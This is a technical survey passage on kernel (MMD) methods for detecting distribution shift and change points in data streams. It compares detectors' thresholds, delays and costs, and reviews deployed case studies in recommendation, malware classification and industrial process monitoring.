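The test gives an alarm when its statistic exceeds a threshold b. *Scan B-Statistic for Kernel Change-Point Detection* (2015) approximates the probability of very large values of the statistic, which lets users calculate b from a chosen average run length without simulation.

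Wei and Xie (2022), in *Online Kernel CUSUM for Change-Point Detection*, avoid relying on a single window length by calculating the scan statistic for every length from 2 to w and taking the largest. Soon after a change, the largest value usually comes from a window that contains only shifted inputs. The calculation for each length builds on the one before, so the detector still takes on the order of Nw² steps per input, as with the Scan B-statistic. Computing the new similarities adds about Nwd steps.

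For large b, the average run length is approximately

√(2π) b exp(b²/2)/w.

At w = 50, raising the threshold b from 4 to 5 increases the average run length before a false alarm from about 600 observations to 67,000. The detection delay is proportional to b, so it grows by only 25%. In simulations, a version of the formula that corrects for skewness gave accurate thresholds for normal data. It was less accurate for exponential and Laplace data, especially at long run lengths, and Wei and Xie suggest using it as a starting point for tuning in those cases.

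The delay is approximately b/(ρ MMD²), where ρ depends on the noise. For a shift in the mean and many reference blocks, the approximations used in the table above simplify this to b√(2d)/Ψ². With b = 4 and Ψ = 1, the delay is 57 inputs in 100 dimensions and 566 in 10,000. The delay grows with √d, as does the sample size for a single test. The proof requires a window at least seven times as long as the delay, so an operator still has to guess the smallest shift worth detecting in order to choose the window.

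Flynn and Yoo's kernel CUSUM is much cheaper. It takes two new inputs and two fresh reference inputs at a time, computes the four-point quantity h from the linear-time MMD test, and updates a total:

Z ← max(0, Z + h − δ).

Subtracting δ makes the total drift downwards when nothing has changed. After a change, the total drifts upwards if MMD² exceeds δ. The detector stores only the total, the previous input and its supply of reference data, and it computes four kernel values for every two inputs. The computation per input is therefore proportional to d and does not grow with the length of the stream, but the statistic is as noisy as that of the linear-time test.

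In one example run, the variance of a one-dimensional normal stream rose from 1 to 4 at observation 200. The kernel detector raised an alarm at observation 225. The ordinary CUSUM, which was given both distributions, raised one at 212. Flynn and Yoo also ran 5,000 simulated streams for each of four changes in four dimensions. Detection delay rose roughly with the logarithm of the run length in all four. A change to a uniform distribution took longest to detect.

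The proven bounds are too loose to set thresholds in practice. In Flynn and Yoo's numerical example, a threshold that guarantees an average run length of 10,000 only limits the delay to about 16,300, which is longer than the run length.

### Detectors without a fixed window

*Maximum Mean Discrepancy on Exponential Windows for Online Change Detection* (Kalinke, Heyden and colleagues, 2025) presents MMDEW, a detector that groups past inputs into buckets whose sizes are powers of two, so users don't have to choose a window. It also needs no reference sample, because it compares older parts of the stream with newer ones.

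Each new input starts a bucket of size 1. Whenever two buckets have the same size, the detector merges them, so after 13 inputs there are buckets of 8, 4 and 1. Each bucket stores the sum of the similarities among its own inputs and, for each older bucket, the sum of the similarities between the two buckets' inputs. These sums are enough to calculate MMD² between all the inputs before a bucket boundary and all those after it. The detector tests every boundary, and after an alarm it discards the buckets before the change.

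To save memory, the detector keeps only about s of the 2^s inputs in a bucket, chosen at random, along with the sums already computed. After a million observations, it holds fewer than 200 inputs. At observation t, comparing the new input with the stored ones takes on the order of d(log t)² steps, and the tests take on the order of (log t)² more.

MMDEW uses the general threshold that holds for every distribution, adapted to samples of unequal size. This threshold is conservative, but the correction for testing several boundaries lowers it. A Bonferroni correction should divide α by the number of tests, which raises the threshold, but *Maximum Mean Discrepancy on Exponential Windows for Online Change Detection* (Kalinke, Heyden and colleagues, 2022 preprint) divides the threshold itself. The correction also ignores the fact that the tests are repeated at every new observation. α in MMDEW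 is therefore best treated as a sensitivity setting, not as a false alarm rate.

Online RFF-MMD, by Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun (2025), in *Optimal Online Change Detection via Random Fourier Features*, keeps the buckets and replaces each input with its random Fourier features at r frequencies. A bucket then needs only the sum of these features and a count, so merging two buckets means adding two vectors. For a boundary with m observations before it and s after it, the detector computes

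√(ms/(m + s)) × MMD

and gives an alarm if the largest value exceeds a threshold. Computing the features takes rd steps per input, and checking the boundaries takes about r log t.

Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun prove guarantees for two thresholds that can be set without any knowledge of the data. A threshold of 6.6 guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000. A second threshold, which rises slowly with the number of observations, keeps the probability of ever giving a false alarm below α. At α = 0.05, this second threshold is 7.7 at observation 10,000 and 8.6 at observation one million.

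These guarantees greatly delay detection. With the usual bandwidth, MMD is about 0.17 when a normal distribution in ten dimensions moves by one standard deviation. The detector would need more than 2,000 shifted inputs to reach 7.7, whereas a single permutation test has 80% power with 30 inputs per sample. Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun prove that the delay is at most a constant times log(2τ/α)/MMD², if the change comes after τ observations and both τ and r are large enough. No detector with the same guarantee can do much better in the worst case over all distributions. But for a fixed shift in the mean in d dimensions, MMD² shrinks like 1/d, so this bound grows in proportion to d. A threshold calibrated to the actual noise gives a delay that grows only with √d.

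The detector NEWMA also uses random features. It keeps two running averages of them, one that forgets old inputs quickly and one that forgets them slowly, and raises an alarm when the averages diverge. The forgetting rates act as window lengths, so the operator still has to choose them.

Jiang and Bodenham's detector, OKAFF, uses the data to set how quickly it discounts old inputs. It keeps a single weighted average of past inputs' features and compares each new input's features with it. If the two differ, the detector gives older inputs less weight. It raises an alarm when the squared length of the average leaves its normal range.

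For a shift in the mean, this statistic responds only during the transition. With a Gaussian kernel, the embeddings of P and the shifted distribution Q have the same length, so when a fraction f of the weight is on shifted inputs, the squared length of the weighted average embedding falls by f(1 − f)MMD². It recovers once the old inputs carry almost no weight, so if OKAFF misses the change during the transition, it can't detect it later.

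The table compares the costs. Dimension appears in every row, because each detector has to read the coordinates of a new input.

| Detector | What it keeps | Approximate steps per input |
|---|---|---|
| Scan B-statistic | N reference blocks, last w inputs | Nwd + Nw² |
| Wei and Xie's kernel CUSUM | N reference blocks, last w inputs | Nwd + Nw² |
| Flynn and Yoo's kernel CUSUM | One total, previous input, reference supply | d |
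| MMDEW | Sampled inputs and sums | d(log t)² |
| NEWMA and OKAFF | A few averages of r features | rd |
| Online RFF-MMD | About log t sums of r features | rd + r log t |

Logarithmic growth in t does not always mean less computation. Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun tested images of 784 pixels with r = 1,000, and gave Wei and Xie's kernel CUSUM 15 reference blocks and a window of 50. At these settings, computing the random features takes about 0.8 million steps per image, while computing the similarities for the kernel CUSUM takes about 0.6 million.

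### Calibrating to a chosen run length

Simulation can replace a loose bound for setting thresholds. *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021) uses it to make the false alarm rate the same at every step. To get an average run length of R, the method simulates many streams without a change from the reference data and sets the first threshold so that a fraction 1/R of them exceed it. It then removes those streams, sets the second threshold from the rest in the same way, and repeats this for each later step.

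The chance of a false alarm at the next step is then about 1/R, however long the monitor has been running. A constant threshold does not keep the chance at this level when the statistic varies more at the start than later. Cobb and colleagues also show that thresholds based on large-sample theory can produce run lengths far from the intended one.

The method stores and reuses similarities. With N reference inputs and B simulated streams, the computation needed for setup falls from order N²B to N² + NB, or from 10 billion to 11 million operations for N = 1,000 and B = 10,000. Once the test is running, the computation per time step falls from order N² to N. Each new similarity still takes d operations to compute.

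### How quickly the detectors reacted

In their preprint on MMDEW, Kalinke and colleagues used six datasets: three of images and one each of gas-sensor readings, phone-sensor readings and traffic records. They sorted each dataset by class, so the distribution changed whenever a new class began. They compared MMDEW with the Scan B-statistic, NEWMA and four other detectors using the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of changes detected.

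MMDEW had the best F1 score on all six datasets when an alarm counted as correct if it came after a change by no more than the average gap between changes, which was 7,000 images for MNIST. When the allowed delay was a quarter as long, MMDEW was best on four datasets. NEWMA and the Scan B-statistic reacted fastest but gave far too many false alarms. Every detector's settings were chosen with knowledge of the true changes, which an operator would not have.

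Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun compared Online RFF-MMD with NEWMA, the Scan B-statistic and Wei and Xie's kernel CUSUM. One set of streams began as a 20-dimensional standard normal distribution and changed after 64 observations to a mixture of normals, a Laplace distribution or a uniform distribution. The other streams changed from images of the digit 0 to images of another digit. Online RFF-MMD had the shortest average detection delay in every case, although the two competing methods that need reference data each received 1,000 extra inputs.

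The calibration may have affected this ranking. Each threshold was set so that a fraction 1/R of the statistic's values exceeded it on unchanged data, where R was the target run length. Because these values come in clusters, the first one arrives after more than R observations on average. How many more depends on how smoothly each statistic changes over time.

Jiang and Bodenham measured run lengths directly. In one experiment, they set four detectors to an average run length of about 500, allowed 50 observations for start-up, and changed a 20-dimensional standard normal stream after 100 observations. The table gives the average detection delay, measured in observations, and its last row gives the share of streams with an alarm before the change.

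| Change | OKAFF | NEWMA | Online RFF-MMD | MMDEW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every mean rises by 1 | 9.1 | 764 | 4.1 | 179 |
| Every mean falls by 4 | 3.4 | 72 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Every variance falls to 0.3 | 12.7 | 861 | 25.0 | 671 |
| Every variance rises to 2.5 | 6.3 | 808 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| False alarm before the change | 5–7% | 38–41% | 9–11% | 10–17% |

At a constant rate of one false alarm per 500 observations, at most 18% of streams would have a false alarm in the first 100 observations. NEWMA raised one in about 40% of streams, because its averages had not settled after 50 observations. Detectors with the same average run length can therefore have very different false alarm rates in their first days of use.

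These shifts are also very large, since raising 20 means by 1 gives Ψ = 4.5. In a separate experiment with 250 start-up observations, every detector except OKAFF took a long time to detect a reduction in the variance of only five coordinates. No detector was best against every change. MMDEW, which did well on sorted images, often missed weak shifts in the mean and reductions in variance, yet it was usually the fastest to detect changes to a mixture of normals. Each of these comparisons favoured the detector its authors designed, so an operator should rerun the leading candidates on recorded data before choosing one.

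### Tests by betting

A permutation test repeated at a fixed α on fresh data will eventually produce a false alarm. An operator could instead divide a total α of 0.05 among all future tests, for example by using 0.05/(k(k + 1)) for test number k. The total then never exceeds 0.05, but the hundredth test would need about 202,000 shuffles.

Anytime-valid tests allow continuous checking without such a schedule. One way to construct them is to bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with a capital of 1 and receives one fresh reference input x and one recent input x′ at a time. Before each pair arrives, the bettor chooses a function f with values between 0 and 1 and a stake λ between 0 and 1. The capital then changes to

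capital × [1 + λ(f(x′) − f(x))].

A good choice for f is a rescaled witness function, estimated from earlier pairs, that is high where recent inputs are more common. If nothing has changed, x and x′ are interchangeable, so the expected value of f(x′) − f(x) is zero whatever f the bettor chose, and no strategy can make the capital grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is then at most α.

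At α = 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm when the capital reaches 20. The operator can check after every pair, stop early or continue for years, and the chance of ever seeing a false alarm remains at most 5%. Suppose that after a change, f is on average 0.2 higher on recent inputs, and the stake is 0.5. If every pair matched this average, the capital would grow by 10% each time and reach 20 after 32 pairs. Real pairs vary, which slows the growth.

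Flynn and Yoo use the same inequality to bound false alarms for their kernel CUSUM. The martingale test of Chatterjee and Ramdas also goes through pairs in order, but its threshold, which comes from the normal distribution, is valid only if the test is run once, at a sample size fixed in advance.

Betting has two drawbacks for long-term monitoring. First, every bet uses up a reference input. If the monitor reuses a fixed reference sample, the betting strategy can fit chance features of that sample and gain capital even when nothing has changed. Second, the capital tends to shrink while there is no shift. If it has fallen to 0.01 when one occurs, it must grow 2,000-fold to trigger an alarm.

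One way to fix the second problem is to start a new bet of 1 with every pair and add up the capital from all the bets. When nothing changes, the expected total after n pairs is n. Raising an alarm when the total reaches R guarantees an average run length of at least R pairs. This method no longer limits the probability of ever having a false alarm, but the monitor can react quickly even after a long quiet period.

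### Inputs that depend on one another

Both permutation and betting tests can fail when successive inputs resemble one another. If neighbouring inputs in a stable stream have a correlation of 0.9 that fades geometrically with distance, the average of a long window has 19 times the variance it would have with independent inputs. A window of 1,000 inputs then contains about as much information on the mean as 53 independent ones.

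Shuffling spreads each run of similar inputs over both samples, so the shuffled samples are more alike than two real windows would be, and the threshold comes out too low. For a test that compares the means of a single coordinate, a nominal false alarm rate of 5% becomes about 65%. More data does not help, because the threshold and the real variation shrink together. A betting test fails for a similar reason, since the bettor can predict the next input from the last one and make money even when the distribution has not changed.

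The simplest remedy is to keep only inputs that are far enough apart in the stream. Taking every thirtieth input in this example reduces the correlation between neighbours to 0.04 but discards 97% of the data. If the dependence comes from groups, such as several images of the same patient, the operator can shuffle by patient instead of by image.

Block permutation keeps all the data. It cuts the stream into blocks longer than the correlation lasts and shuffles the blocks. Two windows of 500 inputs each give 20 blocks of 50, which can be split into two groups of ten in 184,756 ways, so small p-values are still possible. The test controls its false-positive rate only approximately, because inputs on either side of a block boundary remain correlated. The wild bootstrap keeps the inputs in order and multiplies each input's kernel feature by a random weight. Neighbouring inputs get similar weights,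 so the simulated noise is correlated over time, like the real noise.

An operator with a long, stable history can also calculate MMD² between many pairs of past windows and set the alarm level so that only the largest few per cent of these values exceed it. This accounts for dependence in the stream, provided that the two windows in each pair are as far apart in time as the reference and recent windows will be.

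Cumulative sums can also work with dependent data. *Model-Free Change Point Detection for Mixing Processes* (2023) covers streams in which the dependence between inputs weakens as the time between them grows. The detector divides the stream into blocks, calculates the biased estimate of MMD between each block and a fixed reference sample, and subtracts a constant Δ. It then adds up the results from every possible starting block to the present and takes the largest sum. Δ must be larger than the MMD that a typical block shows when nothing has changed, or the sum will grow even without a shift. Stronger dependence raises that level, so the operator needs either a larger Δ, which hides more small shifts, or longer blocks, which delay the alarm.

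## What alarms have been worth in deployed systems

An alarm is useful if it leads the operator to do something worthwhile, such as repairing a sensor or retraining a model that has got worse. The MMD test cannot show whether an alarm is useful, because it compares inputs and does not use the model's errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a shift as harmful when the model's current risk (expected loss), R_t, exceeds its risk under reference conditions, R₀, by more than the operator can accept.

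### Harmful and harmless shifts

Let ℓ(x) be the model's average loss on inputs equal to x. If the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, so does ℓ, and the change in risk is

R_t − R₀ = average of ℓ under Q − average of ℓ under P.

MMD is the largest difference of this kind among functions of length 1 in the kernel's function space, so

|R_t − R₀| ≤ ‖ℓ‖ × MMD(P, Q).

A large MMD can therefore be harmless, for example if inputs move between regions where the model does equally well. Serious harm is also possible at a small MMD if ‖ℓ‖ is large, as it is when the loss rises steeply within a small region. An operator without labels does not know ‖ℓ‖. Under a Gaussian kernel, ‖ℓ‖ is infinite for a loss that jumps from 0 to 1, so the bound places no limit on the harm.

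More data makes harmless alarms more common. With 100 independent coordinates and 2.75 million inputs per sample, the formula for a shift in the mean gives 80% power against a shift of 0.005 standard deviations, which would noticeably affect few models. Larger shifts can also be harmless, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that two-sample tests can raise alarms about them.

An MMD test can also miss a shift that harms the model. Suppose a fault moves 1% of inputs by five standard deviations, and the model gets all of them wrong. If its error rate was 2%, it rises to about 3%, so the model makes about 50% more errors. But the mean of all the inputs moves by only 0.05 standard deviations. With 100 coordinates and 1,000 inputs per sample, an MMD test would detect this about 6% of the time, hardly more than its false alarm rate of 5%.

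### Trendyol's benchmark

Pullu and colleagues tested five detectors on a table of 137.5 million rows from the retailer Trendyol. The table feeds a live recommendation system, but the team injected the drift artificially.

Of the table's 158 single-number columns, 148 contained only zeros. The other ten were three identifiers, the size of each product collection, and six measures of how similar the collection was to a starting product. The team tested 11 coordinates, which were these ten columns and a synthetic label. They left out the table's six columns of embeddings, which had 128 to 415 numbers each.

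The old labeling rule marked a row positive if the collection had any visual similarity to its starting product, and the new rule marked it positive if there was any textual similarity. The rules disagreed on 57% of rows. The team created drift by switching some labels from the old rule to the new one while leaving every feature unchanged, so a monitor that saw only the inputs could not have detected it.

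The team divided the stream into 50 buckets of about 2.75 million rows and started the drift 60% of the way through. The drift was sudden, gradual, incremental or recurring, and each type had a strong and a weak version. At its peak, the strong version changed about 26% of the labels in a bucket, and the weak version changed 1.4%.

| Test | Drifted buckets flagged, strong drift | Drifted buckets flagged, weak drift | Other buckets flagged | Seconds per bucket |
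|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD, random Fourier features | 80.4% | 0% | 3.2% | 2.7 |
| Sliced Wasserstein | 82.7% | 14% | 10% | 5.5 |
| Exact MMD | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 36 |
| KS on each column | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.07 |
| KS on random projections | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.6 |

MMD with random Fourier features gave the best results under strong drift. Across buckets, its statistic had an average correlation of 0.940 with the expected amount of drift, compared with 0.819 for sliced Wasserstein distance. The detection rates are too uncertain to rank these two tests because each scenario ran only once, with at most 21 drifted buckets. For gradual drift, the random-feature test flagged 15 of 21, a detection rate with a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 86%.

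The false positive rate of 3.2% amounts to one bucket per scenario, apparently the same one each time. In bucket 25, before any drift began, the statistic jumped to about 20 times its pre-drift average. The collections in that bucket were 19% larger than in the reference data and their similarity scores were 11–13% lower, so the alarm had detected a real change in the data. The team did not measure any model's accuracy, so it is unknown whether the change mattered.

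The random-feature test avoided further alarms because its threshold came from the stream instead of from permutations. The team took the 99th percentile of the statistic over 29 buckets without drift and rounded it up to 0.003. Some of those buckets also count towards the false positive rate, which makes the rate slightly too low. Without bucket 25, the statistic averages about 0.00006 over the 29 buckets, whereas sampling noise alone would give at most about 0.00001. The reference rows and the stream therefore differed slightly from the start, and a permutation test on this many rows would probably have flagged most buckets.

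The per-column KS test failed because of two identifier columns, with about 5.9 million and 183,000 distinct values. The test compared the first 10,000 reference rows with the first 20,000 rows of each bucket, and the identifiers differed systematically between the two sets. The gap between the cumulative distributions was about 0.20 for the identifiers, with or without drift, and about 0.06 for the label. Removing the identifiers or drawing both samples the same way might have solved the problem, but the team tried neither.

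Exact MMD, run on subsamples of 3,000 rows, also flagged nearly everything. Pullu and colleagues suspect that its bandwidth varied too much between buckets. The identifiers are a simpler possible explanation, since a test on complete rows should also detect the difference in them.

Both of the leading tests failed to detect weak drift reliably. The random-feature test flagged none of the drifted buckets, and sliced Wasserstein flagged 14% of them, compared with 10% of the buckets without drift. At full strength, the strong drift replaced 45% of the old distribution and the weak drift replaced 2.5%. MMD² is proportional to the square of that share, so the weak signal was 324 times smaller. The team tested no strengths in between, so the smallest drift that the test can detect on this table is unknown.

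On a cluster with up to 256 virtual processors, the random-feature test processed each full bucket in 2.7 seconds, while exact MMD took 36 seconds for its 3,000 rows. Across all eight scenarios, the random-feature test used about 19 minutes of the 5.1 hours of computing. These results are evidence that the method can handle many rows, but the data had only 11 coordinates, so they leave its performance on high-dimensional inputs untested.

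### Retraining a malware classifier

Unlike Trendyol's benchmark, *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) acted on its alarms, using them to decide when to retrain classifiers that tell one family of Android malware from another. The data were 23,190 dated samples from five families, with 470 numeric features per sample. For each pair of families, the researchers put one family's samples in date order, divided them into batches of 50 and compared each batch with the one before. After an alarm, they trained a new classifier on 30 samples from the latest batch and 30 from the other family.

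The table gives the average accuracy of a small neural network over all 20 ordered pairs of families.

| When the classifier was retrained | Accuracy | Retraining saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | all |
| After an MMD alarm | 93.8% | 69% |
| After a clustering alarm | 94.8% | 58% |
| After a one-class SVM alarm | 94.9% | 65% |
| Every batch | 96.7% | none |

The one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns the region that contains most of a batch and raises an alarm when the share of later samples outside it changes. It ran much faster than MMD. Berruz Chungata and colleagues suggest that MMD reacts to statistical changes that do not affect the classifier, but did not test this explanation.

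Retraining clearly helped, but it is less clear that the alarms came at good times for it. Retraining after every third batch would have taken about as much work as following the MMD alarms, and the study did not include such a schedule. The results are also optimistic because the researchers tuned the classifiers on the test samples, used the accuracy results to choose the alarm thresholds, and retrained with the true family of every sample, which a live system may not have. Malware authors change their code to evade detection, and these tests were not designed to withstand deliberately misleading inputs.

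Helfstein Rocha and Braghetto (2026), in *Evaluating Data Drift Detection and Its Effects on Machine Learning System Performance*, give another reason to compare alarms with a fixed retraining schedule. They tested detectors that compare one feature at a time, not MMD. After an alarm, they discarded a simple classifier and trained a new one on the latest batch. On average, this beat a classifier that learned from every batch and was never reset. The KS detector triggered the most resets and gave the best average performance, even though it raised too many alarms. On a stream where the labelling rule changed at known points, the alarms did not coincide with those points, so the frequency of the resets may have mattered more than their timing.

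### Updating a model in a sintering plant

Zhao, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series*, applied MMD to records from a Chinese plant that sinters iron ore (heats fine ore until it forms lumps). A neural network predicted five measures of chemical quality, such as iron content, from sensor readings and other process data. Laboratory results arrived after a delay, so they could not immediately show that the predictions had got worse.

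The records covered seven months and 2,283 production cycles of about two hours each. After training on the first 1,500, the system compared the learned features of the latest five cycles with those of the five cycles at its last update. An MMD² of 0.05 triggered a small update to the network's final layer, 0.12 a larger one, and 0.20 an update of the whole network. The system updated before the next prediction. Since the newest cycles had no laboratory results yet, it trained on older, similar cycles and slightly altered copies of them.

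The updated network had lower error than a version that was never updated, whose error rose as the drift accumulated. In a separate comparison, a version with only the alarm-triggered updates was almost as accurate as the full system, while a version without them was clearly worse. The full system's predictions were still poor, explaining on average 23% of the variance in the quality measures, and for iron content they were worse than always predicting the average. Five competing methods all did worse on average. As in the malware study, there was no comparison with updates on a fixed schedule.

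The false alarm rate was also unknown. With windows of five inputs, the biased estimate of MMD² is far from zero even when nothing changes. At the bandwidth Zhao and colleagues used, it would average about 0.35 for many independent features of variance 1, well above the threshold for the strongest update. It would be smaller for features that vary less, so the false alarm rate at a given threshold depends on the scale of the features. An operator who copied the thresholds to another network could get an alarm at every check or none at all.

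### Discounting expected changes

Some shifts are part of normal operation. A street camera's images get darker every evening, so a test that compares a night-time window with a reference sample from the whole day will raise an alarm every night. Using a reference sample taken only at night would solve this simple case, but contexts such as weather or the mix of customers vary in more complicated ways.

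Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, developed a version of the MMD test for such cases. The operator records a context c for every input, such as the time of day. The null hypothesis is then

P(x|c) = Q(x|c) for every context c that occurs in the recent window.

The contexts themselves may become more or less common. The test works as follows:

1. Set aside some of the recent contexts, for example a quarter.
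2. For each of these, use the remaining data to estimate two mean embeddings, one for reference inputs and one for recent inputs, giving more weight to inputs with similar contexts.
3. Compute the squared distance between the two embeddings, and average it over the contexts set aside.
4. Compare the result with values obtained by reassigning the labels "reference" and "recent".

In step 4, a classifier estimates the probability that an input with context c belongs to the recent sample, and each input receives the label "recent" with that probability. The recent sample therefore still contains mostly night-time inputs after every reassignment. Ordinary shuffling would not work because it would spread those inputs over both samples.

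The method assumes that inputs are independent once their contexts are known. It also requires every recent context to occur in the reference sample. If the context is the weather and the reference sample comes from summer, the test has no reference inputs to compare with those from the first snowfall. Its false alarm rate is only approximately correct, because it depends on the accuracy of the classifier's probability estimates.

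Cobb and Van Looveren tried the test on 128-dimensional embeddings of ImageNet photographs from six broad groups, using the model's own predictions as the context. When the recent window contained only some of the predicted groups, the false alarm rate stayed close to the intended rate. The test was more powerful than ordinary MMD when the content of one or two groups changed, but had no advantage when three or more changed.

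Discounting a context can also hide a harmful shift. In the earlier pneumonia example, a rise in the share of women made the model's positive results less reliable. A test with the patient's sex as its context would, by design, not flag that shift. Before using such a test, the operator should check on labelled reference data that the model works about equally well in every context the test will discount.

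### Estimating the model's error

Another approach is to reproduce the shift on reference data, where the labels are known, and measure the model's error there. Suppose a model misclassifies 4% of men and 10% of women, and the share of women rises from 50% to 75%. Reweighting the reference data to match raises the estimated error from 7% to 8.5%. This estimate assumes that the error within each group has not changed and that the reference data contain enough examples of each group.

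Leest and colleagues point out that the same change in the inputs can have different causes. If more records have an income of zero, the company may have more customers without income, or a fault may be erasing the values. In the first case, the operator should give more weight to reference customers without income. In the second, the operator should erase income from some reference records and run the model on them again. The two procedures can give very different estimates of the model's performance. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved the estimates of current performance and of how much a repair would help. The method requires the operator to know the cause.

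Disagreement tests look for inputs on which models that agree on the reference data can give different predictions. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes one such test, Detectron, which trains a second model to agree with the deployed model on reference inputs but disagree with it on recent ones. If the second model disagrees much more often than it would on new reference data, the test reports a harmful shift.

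The monitor by Nguyen and colleagues, CALD, adapts this idea to models for tabular data that work without retraining for each task. It briefly adjusts the model's final part to minimize

loss on known cases + β × loss for repeating its original predictions on the recent batch,

where β is normally 1. If the recent batch resembles the known cases, the two goals conflict, and the loss on the known cases stays high. If the batch is unfamiliar, the conflict is weaker and that loss falls further, so a low value triggers the alarm. The threshold comes from K trial runs on batches without a shift. The false alarm rate is then at most α + 1/(K + 1), or 6% for α = 0.05 and K = 99.

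This guarantee holds only if the operator fixes all settings in advance. Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rate for their main comparison using batches they knew were shifted, so the guarantee does not apply there. Their proof that a shift lowers the loss on the known cases covers only extreme shifts. The theorem's condition did not hold on any of the ten datasets where they checked it, although the predicted weakening of the conflict appeared on nine. In their benchmark of 14 datasets, CALD detected harmful shifts at least as well as 15 other methods and raised fewer alarms about harmless shifts.

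A third option is to train a second model to predict the deployed model's errors and monitor those predictions. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) summarizes work by Amoukou and colleagues that takes this approach. The predictions are useful only if the second model stays accurate after the shift, and the same unfamiliar inputs may cause errors in both models.

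All these methods need some link between the reference labels and the recent inputs. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) states the usual assumption for harmful covariate shift, that p(y|x) stays the same. If the correct label for an input changes, an estimate made without new labels can be wrong by any amount.

A small random sample of new labels removes that assumption. Prediction-powered estimation combines it with predicted errors on all the recent inputs:

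estimated error = average predicted error on all recent inputs + average of (actual − predicted error) on the labelled ones.

Suppose the predicted error averages 4% over 10,000 recent inputs. On 200 labelled inputs, it averages 5% while the actual error is 9%. Adding this difference of four percentage points to the 4% gives an estimate of 8%, with a standard error of about two percentage points. The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, as long as the labelled inputs are a random sample of the recent ones. They would not be a random sample if the only patients with labels were those whom doctors chose to examine further.
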